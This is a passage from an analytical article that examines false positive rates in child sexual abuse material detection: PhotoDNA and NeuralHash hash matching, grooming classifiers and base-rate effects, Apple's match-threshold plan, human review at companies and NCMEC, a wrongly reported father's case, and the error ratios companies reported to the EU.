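When matches are rare, the right-hand side is very close to (N−1)/2ⁿ′, which gives:

**2ⁿ′ ≈ N(N−1)/q**

N is 197,970 after the duplicates are subtracted. At a threshold of 150, one false pair involves two photos, so q is 2, 2ⁿ′ is about 19.6 billion and n′ is 34.2 bits. At 175, q is 64, 2ⁿ′ is about 612 million and n′ is 29.2 bits. PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits therefore distinguish celebrity portraits about as well as 34 ideal bits would at the first threshold and 29 at the second.

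Now suppose a company checks one harmless portrait against a list of D entries. The portrait avoids a match with any one entry with a probability of 1 − 1/2ⁿ′, and it has to do so D times. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ′)^D, or, as long as the result is small:

**f ≈ D/2ⁿ′**

This is the false positive rate f for portraits, and it doubles when the list doubles in length. The rates for lists of one million or more entries come from the researchers.

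| Entries on the list (D) | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.0004% | 0.013% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| 10 million | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 100 million | 0.51% | 16.1% |

At a threshold of 150 and with 10 million entries, about one portrait in 2,000 would falsely match at least one entry. The stricter threshold cuts the errors to about 1/32 of their number.

Real lists have grown this way. The first list Farid and his colleagues used to test PhotoDNA had 12 entries, and he told Fairbrother that it had since grown to 80,000. By 2021, the IWF alone had more than a million unique image hashes, according to Farid. An error rate measured with a short list would be out of date today even if the software had not changed.

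Faster searching doesn't reduce false matches. Farid explains that a company can arrange its list as a tree, so that doubling the list adds only one comparison to each search. But the search skips only entries too distant to match, so it still finds any false match.

The matching threshold and the list can't be chosen separately. An organisation that adds images to a list will find more abuse material, but it also slightly raises the chance of a false match for everybody whose photos are checked against it. To keep that chance constant as the list grows, companies would have to make the threshold stricter, and would then miss more altered copies.

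### One in 50 billion images or comparisons

The Leuven test involved about 20 billion comparisons and produced one false pair at a threshold of 150. That error rate, 1 in 20 billion comparisons, is only two and a half times Farid's figure of 1 in 50 billion. But for a single portrait checked against a million entries, the error rate is about 1 in 20,000, which is 2.5 million times his figure. Whether the test refutes his figure therefore depends largely on whether he meant errors per comparison or per image checked.

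The 2008 requirement limited how often the technology could "misclassify an image", so it counted errors per image. The European Commission refers to a rate of false positives, which most readers would also take to be per image. But in the 2021 interview, Farid described the compromise in PhotoDNA as making sure "that we don't misidentify two images". That sounds like a comparison between two pictures, and counting errors per pair would be a natural way to measure how distinct a hash is.

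A claim about comparisons would also be much easier to test than one about images. A company would have to check about 150 billion harmless images without an error to show with 95% confidence that software wrongly flags fewer than one in 50 billion. At its 2024 volume, Microsoft would need almost 16 years to do that. But 550,000 images form 150 billion pairs, which a laboratory could compare using ordinary computers. A claim about comparisons could therefore have been based on such a test, though this doesn't show that anyone ran one.

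An error rate of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA has very different consequences depending on whether it is per image or per comparison. If PhotoDNA wrongly flags one image in 50 billion, Microsoft's 9.6 billion images a year would produce a wrong flag about every five years. If it errs once in 50 billion comparisons and the list has a million entries, it would wrongly flag one image in 50,000, or 192,000 a year. A politician who quotes the rate without its unit could mean either. For its 2021 plan, Apple claimed an error rate per account instead, of less than one in a trillion per year.

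Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compare the number with rates per image and conclude that the real rates are "many orders of magnitude higher", ranging from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 10 depending on the collection and the scale. For PhotoDNA, these rates are mostly projections. In the test itself, about 1 photo in 100,000 was involved in a false match at a threshold of 150, and about 1 in 3,000 at 175. PhotoDNA's rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 only when the researchers project the results at 175 to a million images, or those at 150 to far more than 10 million.

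The result for the stricter threshold also rests on a single false pair. If PhotoDNA's true rate were exactly 1 in 50 billion comparisons, a test of this size would still find at least one false pair about a third of the time. Even if we treat all the comparisons as independent, one false pair is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1 in 4 billion to 1 in 800 billion. The figure of 34.2 bits and the whole column for threshold 150 are subject to the same uncertainty. The researchers' projection fitted the observed matches well at higher thresholds, but they say one match is too few for a comparison at 150.

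The 32 false pairs at a threshold of 175 are much firmer evidence. At a rate of 1 in 50 billion comparisons, the expected number was 0.4. So for portraits, Farid's number is wrong at that threshold whether it refers to images or to comparisons. At 150, it is wrong if it refers to images but could still be right if it refers to comparisons.

### From celebrities to private messages

Celebrity portraits are close to the worst case for this kind of software. Most of the people in CelebA face the camera, more than 70% are white, and the pictures have little background to tell them apart. Ordinary traffic includes landscapes, receipts and screenshots, and the photos without people produced no false matches. A harmless portrait can only match a listed image with a similar layout, and many abuse images presumably show more than a face, so the D in the formula should count only the entries that could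 plausibly be confused with a portrait.

The companies' figures also suggest that errors are rarer in practice. Google's reviewers rejected ten hash matches in the EU in 2024. At a rate of one false match per 20,000 portraits, ten would mean that Google checked only about 200,000 portraits from the EU all year, which is hard to believe. Google may use a stricter threshold, a shorter list or different software, any of which would explain the gap.

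Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's 0.12% for 2024 as being in line with their estimates for PhotoDNA. The similarity doesn't support their estimates, because Meta's figure is a share of flagged items and theirs is a share of harmless images.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often PhotoDNA wrongly flags images in real traffic, because the thresholds are secret and researchers can't lawfully collect abuse images to test on. The claim that it wrongly flags only one image in 50 billion therefore remains unsupported. For some material, errors could be more frequent than the test suggests, since abusers often blur faces to hide their identity, and blurring increased false matches. Ofcom adds that people can deliberately alter harmless images to match a listed one.

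The only account of Microsoft's response comes from the researchers, who describe "constructive discussions" about the shortcomings they found. They also write that PhotoDNA is continually updated to reduce false positives. Farid made his remarks about 1 in 50 billion in 2019 and 2021, so he was not responding to the study.

In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, defends the technology in general terms but doesn't discuss the Leuven results. He writes that if two signatures match, the underlying files match. For practical purposes, this is true of cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256, which he has just mentioned. But he then uses the same idea to explain how companies detect abuse images, for which they also rely on PhotoDNA. Two matching PhotoDNA hashes show only that the pictures are similar by the software's measure. Sexton does accept that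 detection needs human oversight and "robust redress mechanisms for false positives", which would make little sense if a match were proof.

An organisation with a real list could measure the error rate directly. If the IWF compared 200,000 harmless photos, including photos of faces, with a million of its hashes, it would make 200 billion comparisons, ten times as many as the Leuven test. It could then publish the number of false matches at each threshold without revealing any images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM data to help test their results, but none had agreed when they submitted the paper.

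## Errors in classifying new images and conversations

Anyone can check a hash match by comparing the two pictures, but a classifier flags new photos and conversations that have no original to compare, so somebody has to judge what they show. Supporters of classifiers cite accuracy figures of 87%, 92% and 99%. These figures measure different things, and none is the share of harmless chats or pictures that the software flags in everyday use.

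### From a chat to a score

Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone in grooming chat*, trained two programs to recognise grooming. The older type, which is easier to follow, first gives each word in a chat a number that is high if the word is common in that chat but rare in others. The usual formula multiplies the word's share of the chat by ln(N/n), where N is the number of chats in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If "webcam" makes up 2% of a chat and appears in 100 of 10,000 chats, its number is 0.02 × ln(100), or about 0.09. "The" appears in almost every chat, so its number is close to zero however often people write it.

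The program, a support vector machine, then treats each chat as a point in a space with one dimension for every word. It looks for the boundary that best separates the grooming chats in its training data from the harmless ones. A new chat's score depends on which side of the boundary the chat falls on and how far from it.

The other program was a small version of Meta's language model LLaMA. It processes the text directly and can use word order and context, but it is harder to tell why it gave a chat a high score. Image classifiers use visual features instead of words. The chat platform Discord built one on CLIP, an open-source model that links images with text.

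Many tools express the score as a probability. The European Commission describes grooming detectors that rate a conversation on a series of characteristics and combine the ratings into an estimated probability of grooming. Such an estimate can be badly wrong on a service with few groomers. Suppose half the chats in the training data were grooming, and a new chat scores 0.9. In the training data, the odds that such a chat is grooming are 9 to 1, so its features are nine times as likely in a grooming chat as in a harmless one. If only one chat in 10,000 on the service is grooming, the odds become:

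**9 × 1/9,999 ≈ 1/1,100**

The chat appears to have a 90% probability of being grooming, but the real probability is about 0.09%. The score would have to be 0.9999 for the real probability to be 50%. Developers can correct for this if they know how rare grooming is on the service, but they usually have to guess the rate.

### Where to set the cut-off

A company's threshold for flagging a chat depends on how bad it thinks each kind of error is. Suppose it considers missing a groomer 100 times worse than sending a harmless chat to a moderator. If p is the real probability of grooming, the company should flag a chat whenever 100p is greater than 1−p, or when p is above about 1%. About 99 in 100 chats just above that threshold would be harmless, but flagging them would still fit the company's priorities.

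If a flag led straight to a police report, the company might consider both errors equally bad and flag only chats with a p above 50%. For the classifier in the example, the two policies correspond to cut-off scores of 0.99 and 0.9999. A small change in the cut-off can therefore reflect a very different view of how much a wrong accusation matters.

Researchers also differ in how they weigh false positives against missed cases. Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues (2025) write in *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming* that people generally consider a false positive less serious than a missed case. Hamm and McKeever call the balance an ethical question and give both errors equal weight.

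### Age, consent and context

No cut-off works well if harmless and harmful content get similar scores. Suppose a father photographs his two-year-old in the bath and sends the picture to her grandmother. A classifier can use pose and framing, which often distinguish a family snapshot from an abuse image. But the picture is innocent partly because of who took it, for whom and why. The pixels contain none of that information, and the same file could also turn up in an offender's collection.

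Age is also hard to judge from a picture. The law on intimate pictures changes when a person turns eighteen, but someone just under that age can look the same as someone just over it. The blogger vrypan (2026), an opponent of general scanning, cites a European Parliament study that identifies consensual pictures between teenagers as a known weakness of classifiers.

Chats between teenagers pose the same problem. Hamm and McKeever describe the typical stages of grooming. The adult makes friends with the child, asks personal questions, finds out whether parents are watching, and makes the relationship feel exclusive. Sexual topics follow, and then perhaps a meeting. Two sixteen-year-olds who fall in love may go through nearly all of these stages, including asking whether anyone's parents are at home. The main difference is that neither is an adult manipulating a child. Profile ages would help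 a classifier if everyone gave them truthfully, but a groomer can pose as a teenager.

Earlier messages may show whether two people know each other from school. For this reason, *Fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023), by the European digital rights group EDRi, says that grooming detection may require parts of the message history. More context could make the software more accurate, but would also require it to process more of the couple's private conversation. If the software rescored the chat after every message, it would also have many chances to raise a false alarm over a long relationship.

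Wilde argues that it is unclear whether an error rate can be well defined for new material, because moderators, police officers and judges may disagree about the same picture. An error rate then measures how often the software's classification differs from that of whoever did the checking. Known material doesn't raise this problem, since a picture either is a copy of a listed image or isn't.

### What the 87% and the 92% measure

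Yubo's 87% figure for grooming detection is the share of automatically flagged cases that its moderators confirmed. It therefore measures precision, although the European Commission calls it an "accuracy rate", and it depends on how the moderators judge each case. A factsheet from the children's charity Terre des Hommes gives 88% for Microsoft's grooming detection "before human review", which is probably the same kind of figure.

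After Yubo's 87%, the Commission cites a research figure of 92% from Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, who pooled results from papers published between 2012 and October 2024. The 92% is overall accuracy, the share of all test conversations that the software classified correctly. It applies only to multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, and apparently rests on five results from three papers. The researchers call this the highest accuracy in their abstract, but their results include two other types of model at 94% and 95%.

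Only one paper reported specificity, the share of harmless conversations that the software does not flag, so the researchers left specificity out of the meta-analysis. The false positive rate, f, is one minus specificity. The meta-analysis therefore has no pooled estimate of f, even for test data.

The review is inconsistent about how many papers it covers, with 33 in the abstract, 40 in the text and 47 listed in the overview. All but five of the 47 used chats from Perverted Justice, a US group whose adult members posed as children online to catch offenders, or from PAN12, a 2012 competition collection that includes such chats. In most of this research, the "child" in the grooming chats was therefore an adult decoy, and a program could do well on such data partly by recognising how these decoys write.

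Some of the chats labelled harmless in PAN12 are sexual conversations from Omegle, a website that connected strangers, and may not resemble messages between two sixteen-year-olds who know each other from school. According to Hamm and McKeever, some of these chats may also contain grooming, because PAN12's compilers labelled them by source without judging their content.

Only 3% of the conversations in PAN12 involve a groomer, so software that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate on the full collection, which is better than 92%. The comparison is rough because many researchers use only part of PAN12, often leaving out short chats, which can change the share of conversations that involve grooming.

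Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues also report support vector machines' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (the share of grooming that the software detects). The best was 0.98, on PAN12, and the worst was 0.47, in a 2015 paper by Cheong and colleagues that used chats from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children. Software with an F1 score of 0.47 might, for example, find 47% of the grooming and be right in 47% of its flags. A high score on PAN12 therefore doesn't guarantee a high score elsewhere, though one paper can't show how classifiers perform on children's chats in general.

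The averages for the multilayer perceptron allow a rough estimate of f. Its precision was 81% and its recall 78%. If a share π of the test conversations was grooming, the software missed 0.22π and correctly flagged 0.78π. With 19 wrong flags for every 81 right ones, the wrong flags amount to about 0.18π. Both kinds of error together make up 8% of all conversations, so:

**0.22π + 0.18π = 0.08, and π = 20%**

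The wrong flags are then 3.6% of all conversations, or about 4.5% of the harmless ones. The averages come from partly different papers, so these figures are only an indication that grooming was far more common in the tests than it would be on an ordinary messaging service.

### One grooming conversation in 10,000

Suppose a classifier detects 92% of grooming conversations and correctly clears 92% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is 92% for any mix of the two. If 100 out of a million conversations are grooming, the classifier flags 92 of them, along with 8% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 79,992. Only 92 of its 80,084 flags are correct, or about 0.1%.

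For half of its flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only 92 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 0.009%, or 1 in 10,900. That is about 870 times lower than 8%. To reach Yubo's 87%, it could wrongly flag only about 14, or 1 in 73,000.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| One grooming conversation in | Share of flags that are right | f at which half are right |
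|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 108 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1 in 1,090 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 109,000 |

The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) proposes a different standard, under which scanning is not technically feasible if it produces more errors than police can process. The scanning in the example would almost certainly fail this standard, since it would produce 80,000 wrong flags a day on a service with a million daily conversations. The organisation also expects more errors in detecting new images than known ones, and more still in detecting grooming.

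### The scientists' letter of December 2026

In an open letter against general scanning, their fifth since July 2023, scientists say nobody can currently build a reliable system for new material with error rates below a few percent. The letter had 594 signatures on 1 December, and Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* later counted 629. F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*, a German summary, says the scientists warn that even an error rate of a few percent would send intimate data on millions of innocent people to the authorities, including pictures, user names and locations. They also fear that scanning would intimidate teenagers, for whom they consider sexting a normal phase of development.

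If "error rates" means only the false positive rate, Yubo's figures contradict the letter. If Yubo's software flagged 3% of harmless conversations, at least one in six conversations on the app would have to be grooming for 87% of its flags to be right, even if the software missed none. That is hard to believe, so Yubo's f must be far below 3% at its chosen cut-off.

In a September 2025 letter that Breyer quotes, scientists warned of "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates". The warning makes more sense if it means that both rates can't be low at once. Yubo's 87% doesn't measure how much grooming its software misses.

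Some research software achieves low rates of both errors on PAN12. Hamm and McKeever list a program by Borj and colleagues with 99% precision and 96% recall, so it missed 4% of the grooming conversations. If 3% of its test conversations were grooming, its false positive rate was about 0.03%. With one grooming conversation in 10,000, about 24% of its flags would be right. Moderators on a small service could probably cope with that. If filtering out short chats raised the share of grooming in the test above 3%, the false positive rate was higher and the 24% estimate is too optimistic.

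Hamm and McKeever's fine-tuned LLaMA achieved an F1 score of 0.99 at identifying groomers among chat participants in PAN12, so the claim that error rates can't go below a few percent doesn't hold for that dataset. The claim could still be true of private messages, where children are real, slang changes and groomers adapt. The poor result on MovieStarPlanet suggests this, although that paper is old and language models have improved greatly since.

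Companies could provide better evidence. Yubo should be able to calculate its false positive rate from its own records, but measuring how much grooming it misses would be much harder. If one conversation in 10,000 involved grooming, moderators would have to read a million randomly chosen private conversations to find about a hundred cases, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

### Abuse that is on no list

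Child-protection organisations and developers argue that without classifiers, companies would miss abuse that nobody has catalogued yet. Yubo's figures support this. In 2023 it suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU: 6,780 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child, 938 for sharing new abuse images and two for sharing known images. Other users may have reported some of these accounts before the software flagged them, but hash matching alone would have found almost none.

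Developers also say that companies can set the cut-off high. Thorn, for example, gives a figure of 99% precision for its image classifier. The European Commission took this figure from a 2021 announcement that the tool was available on Amazon's online marketplace. The same cut-off could give far lower precision on family photos.

A high cut-off can also mean that the software misses most of the abuse. In the grooming meta-analysis, random forest models had an average precision of 99% but found only 25% of the grooming. A child-protection organisation could reasonably argue that finding a quarter is much better than finding none, but a law requiring companies to find most new abuse would rule out such a high cut-off.

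ECLAG pointed out in 2023 that under the draft EU law, detection would cover only risky parts of a service, for a limited period. This would help if grooming were much more common there. But even if one in 100 conversations there involved grooming, nine out of ten flags in the example above would be wrong, so the software would also need to improve.

Sexton compares the different safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another, because one safeguard can catch harmful content that another misses. Adding safeguards to catch more of this content usually produces more false positives too, but the effect depends on how a company combines them. Suppose two independent classifiers each detect 70% of grooming and wrongly flag 1% of harmless chats. If a flag from either is enough, they detect 91% of grooming but wrongly flag about 2% of harmless chats. If both have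 to agree, wrong flags fall to 0.01%, but detection falls to 49%.

A company could also respond to a flag with something milder than a report. Scheffler and Mayer's survey of content moderation under encryption, *SoK* (2023), suggests that a weaker response may be appropriate where machine learning identifies content less reliably than a list would. For example, an app could warn a teenager that a conversation looks like grooming without telling anyone else. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023) stresses how much harm a quick warning to a child can prevent. A mistaken warning about a boyfriend would do far less damage than a mistaken report to the police. But if 870 warnings were wrong for every one that was right, teenagers would soon ignore them all.

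## How thresholds, human review and appeals filter wrong flags

A mistaken report is more serious than a mistaken warning, which a teenager can ignore, because the person reported can lose their email account and be investigated by the police. A company can prevent some of these reports by waiting until an account has several matches, which removes nearly all scattered errors. It can also have an employee check the file, which will usually catch a mistaken hash match. Family photos that look like abuse are much harder to filter out. The company can correct mistakes afterwards if users appeal, but those users seldom win.

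### Apple's plan to wait for 30 matches

Apple (2021) planned to use an elaborate version of the several-matches rule to look for known CSAM in iCloud Photos. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, each phone would compute the photo's NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list built into the operating system. The phone would have no access to the result, but it would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only if the account passed a match threshold, initially about 30. Phones would also add dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches of anyone below the threshold.

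Above the threshold, Apple would receive a low-resolution copy of each matching photo and learn nothing about the others. A second perceptual hash would then have to confirm the matches, a step Apple added to catch harmless pictures that somebody had doctored to fool NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork's blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that the second hash also has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew both hashes might create a picture that matched both.

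Finally, an employee would look at the copies, and Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC only if the copies showed CSAM. Apple doesn't have the listed images, so the employee would have no originals to compare with the user's photos. The review would also catch lawful pictures that were listed by mistake. To keep such pictures off the list, Apple would use only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied.

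Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion, and elsewhere stated this as a yearly rate. At that yearly rate, a billion accounts would produce fewer than one wrongly flagged account every thousand years, on average.

To choose the match threshold, Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. It then assumed a false match rate of one in a million. Apple described this safety margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one. Apple also assumed that every customer had more photos than its largest customer actually had. Its numbers imply an assumed library of about 5.8 million photos. Based on these assumptions, Apple set the threshold at 30 matches. Educated Guesswork calls this procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody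 is attacking the system.

### The chance of reaching 30

An account with n harmless photos can expect λ = nf false matches. If the errors are independent and rare, the number of false matches follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least 30 is:

**P(30 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over k from 0 to 29**

For an account with 100,000 photos, this gives:

| Assumed f | Expected false matches (λ) | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 30 |
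|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 9.5% | less than 1 in 10⁶² |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

In the middle row, nearly every account has a false match, but hardly any have 30. Raising the match threshold from 30 to 40 would bring the chance of wrongly flagging an account back below one in a trillion. In the bottom row, the threshold would have to be about 180, and many real offenders would also go unflagged.

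The rule therefore works only if f is low enough. Lewis, in *Revisiting First Impressions*, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million test photos showed or how long the list was, and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of pictures alike. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches. That result is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 170,000, about six times the worst case Apple assumed. At that rate, an account with 100,000 such pictures would average 0.6 false matches, and its chance of reaching 30 would still be negligible.

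Portraits could be a bigger problem. From their test on celebrity photos, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that NeuralHash would wrongly match 0.06% of portraits when comparing them with a million other images. An account with 100,000 such portraits could expect about 60 false matches, twice the threshold of 30. If only one in ten of the account's photos were such a portrait, it could expect about six false matches, and its chance of reaching the threshold would be about 1 in 400 billion.

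### Many photos of one face

All these figures assume that errors are independent, but lookalike photos tend to be flagged together. Suppose the 100,000 photos in an account consist of 2,000 series of 50 nearly identical portraits, and NeuralHash matches either all or none of the photos in a series. If f is one in a million, the expected number of false matches is still 0.1, but the account has about a 1 in 500 chance of at least 50 false matches.

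It is too pessimistic to assume that a false match for one photo extends to its whole series. In the Leuven test, NeuralHash missed about two-thirds of the near-duplicates, so a false match might extend to only about a third of the series. That would be around 17 photos out of 50, which is below the threshold of 30, though a series of 100 could reach it. But the researchers counted only identical hashes, and they say Apple's documents suggest that Apple would have accepted near matches too. If so, a false match for one photo would make false matches for the rest of its series more likely than the test implies.

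Errors may also be concentrated on particular people. For example, one customer in 1,000 might have a face that NeuralHash tends to confuse with a listed image, so that one in 1,000 of that customer's photos matches, while nobody else ever gets a false match. The average f would still be one in a million, but each affected customer would have about 100 false matches in 100,000 photos and would almost certainly pass the match threshold. Apple could have detected this pattern in its test only by counting matches for each photo owner, and it reported only a total.

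The second hash and the reviewer should still clear most of these people. Their photos would reach the reviewer only if the second hash made the same mistakes as the first, and a reviewer who saw 50 ordinary portraits would not report them. But Apple withdrew the plan before using it, so the one-in-a-trillion claim is a calculation that has not been tested on real accounts.

The match threshold also protects people who have fewer than 30 listed images. For 2024, Google told the European Commission that it had found 1,824 items of CSAM in the EU and reported 503 accounts for sending at least one. Since each account sent at least one item, at most 45 could have sent 30 or more. Photo libraries grow over years, so Apple would probably have caught a larger share, but it would still have missed some people with real abuse images. Waiting for 30 matches makes even less sense in a search for new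 material, because a single picture may be the only sign that a child is in danger.

### Who looks at a flagged file

All five companies that reported to the European Commission said trained staff audit the files found by hash matching, but an audit can cover only a sample. The Commission lists systematic review before reporting only for possible new CSAM, and only for Google in 2023.

Sometimes the police are the first to look at a flagged file. *United States v. Luke Wilson*, a 2021 US appeals court ruling, describes how Google reported four email attachments because its software matched them to images that employees had previously classified as child pornography. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments before an officer of a San Diego task force viewed them.

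Defenders of scanning often assume more checks than some flags receive. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) considers what would happen if somebody sent doctored pictures to an innocent person to get that person investigated. Levy, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson, of the intelligence agency GCHQ, expect "multiple independent checks" to prevent a referral to the police. This is reasonable when a company's moderator and then an NCMEC analyst open each file, but not if the company forwards its software's matches unopened and NCMEC passes them on.

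NCMEC couldn't have examined every report closely. It received 29.3 million reports in 2021, about 80,000 a day, and had 40 analysts, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). If all 40 had worked every day, each would have had 2,000 reports a day, or about 14 seconds per report in an eight-hour shift. Most reports concerned images NCMEC already knew, so the analysts concentrated on possible new victims.

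### What Stanford found in 2024, and what has changed

In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues studied the CyberTipline, which companies use to send reports to NCMEC. They interviewed 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society and spent three days at NCMEC, according to the summary in Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. Interviewees considered the system enormously valuable, but police struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports could look the same, each describing a user who had uploaded one image, even if one would lead nowhere and the other to a child who was still being abused.

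Part of the problem was the "File Viewed by Company" checkbox on the reporting form. Under the 2021 ruling, US authorities need a warrant to open a reported file unless somebody at the company has viewed it. Companies often left the box empty. NCMEC then couldn't open the file either, so its analysts weren't allowed to check the reports that most needed a second look. The companies had understandable reasons for not viewing the files, since they had too few reviewers and wanted to spare them from seeing the same abuse repeatedly.

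The unopened files also included a large number of memes. People share some abuse images out of outrage or as a tasteless joke, and companies still have to report them because they are illegal. These are not false positives, but police rarely want to investigate them. If a company ticks the "Potential Meme" box on the form, NCMEC marks the report as informational so that US police can easily set it aside. According to Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, many companies don't tick the box, perhaps because small changes to a picture defeat automatic recognition or because the companies haven't invested in the engineering.

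NCMEC could do little to make companies fill in the form properly. A court had ruled in 2016 that NCMEC counts as part of the government or as its agent. If NCMEC told companies what to search for, their voluntary searches could become warrantless government searches, and courts might throw out the evidence. NCMEC was therefore reluctant even to put good practice in writing.

Three months after the study appeared, its co-author Pfefferkorn (2024) wrote in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that there had already been several key improvements. *The CyberTipline* mentions the REPORT Act, in which the US Congress addressed the liability of cloud companies that provide services to NCMEC. This could help NCMEC use modern machine-learning tools, which restrictions on cloud services had made difficult. The act also requires companies to keep reported material for a year. The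 previous requirement was 90 days, and the material was often gone by the time police asked for it. But the act doesn't require anyone to open a file before reporting it.

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of files in NCMEC's reports about the EU nearly halved, while its grooming reports rose from 7,691 to 106,069, according to the European Commission. Reviewers therefore have more conversations to read, which takes longer than looking at a picture.

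### The father whom Google reported

A human reviewer failed to catch one of the best-documented wrong flags. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times identifies only as Mark, noticed a painful swelling in his toddler's genital area. It was a Friday night during the pandemic, and a nurse asked the family to send photos before a video consultation the next morning. Mark took them with his Android phone, and his wife sent them to the doctor, who prescribed antibiotics. The boy soon recovered.

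Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's cloud, where a classifier flagged them. Google's reviewers looked at them and judged them to be CSAM. Two days after taking the photos, Mark learned that Google had disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal.

Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. Without the number and email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for many of his other accounts. He had once worked on a large technology company's tool for removing videos, and he assumed a person would quickly correct the mistake. He filled in the appeal form and explained the infection. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation.

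By then the San Francisco police were investigating Mark. Within a week of the photos, an investigator obtained search warrants for everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history, messages, photos and videos. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned about the investigation from a letter in December.

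Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. He considered suing, but decided it probably wasn't worth $7,000. Google later told the newspaper that it stood by its decision. Its head of child safety operations said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, and that a further search of the account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video, but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. EFF, a US digital rights group, says that Google employees looked through his entire photo collection.

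A father in Houston had almost the same experience that weekend. Police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the paediatrician. According to Pixel Envy's blog post *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, neither man ever got his account back, though one recovered some of the data that Google had given to the police. A mother in Colorado got her account back after four months, once The New York Times had asked Google about her case.

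The reporter, who saw Mark's photos, found Google's decision to flag them understandable. The photos explicitly showed a child's genitals, and only the circumstances made them innocent. A second moderator looking at the same photos might well have agreed with the first. Further reviewers help most when they make different mistakes or have different information. Here the police had access to the whole account, but they needed a warrant and had to search Mark's private life to clear him.

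NCMEC told the newspaper that Google's ability to find such images was an example of the system working as it should. In 2021, the center alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, including both men's sons.

### What the appeals and error ratios measure

The companies' figures for the EU make such cases look rare. These are the error ratios that the European Commission published in November 2025, with each company's method of counting:

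| | 2023 | 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers rejected, divided by all hash matches |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored and account actions reversed, divided by items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action, divided by all flagged cases |
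| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed, divided by appeals |
| Microsoft | none | none | Said it had too little data |

The Commission writes that these ratios measure the technology alone, without human review. That fairly describes Google's and Yubo's ratios, and most of the mistakes they count probably never affected a user. But Meta's ratio counts mistakes that got past any review by its staff and had already led Meta to remove something or restrict an account.

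The companies also reported how many users complained and how many of them succeeded:

| | Appeals in 2023 | Successful | Appeals in 2024 | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (accounts) | 297 | 10 (3.4%) | 216 | 19 (8.8%) |
| Meta (items) | 254,500 | 11,600 (4.6%) | 76,900 | 1,800 (2.3%) |
| Yubo (accounts) | 1,159 | about 50 (4.3%) | 31 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 0 | – | 1 | not stated |
| Microsoft | 0 | – | 0 | – |

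Applying Meta's method to Yubo's numbers gives a much lower error ratio. In 2023, Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU and restored about 50, so its ratio would be 0.65% instead of 20%. For 2024, it would be zero instead of 13%. The software and its mistakes are the same under either method. Yubo looks far less accurate than Meta in the Commission's table largely because it counts the errors that its moderators caught.

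Google's ratio changes in the other direction. In 2024 it restored 19 accounts and reported 503, so it may have wrongly suspended about 3.8% of the accounts, seven times the 0.54% in the table. The comparison is rough, because Google may have suspended some of the 19 the year before and restored others for reasons unrelated to the pictures.

Meta's error ratio counts only successful appeals as mistakes, and in 2024 users appealed about 5% of its decisions. If the other 95% were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Meta would have made about 35,000 wrong decisions instead of 1,800, an error ratio of 2.3% instead of 0.12%. The real ratio could be lower, because people who have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, or higher, because Meta may have rejected some justified appeals.

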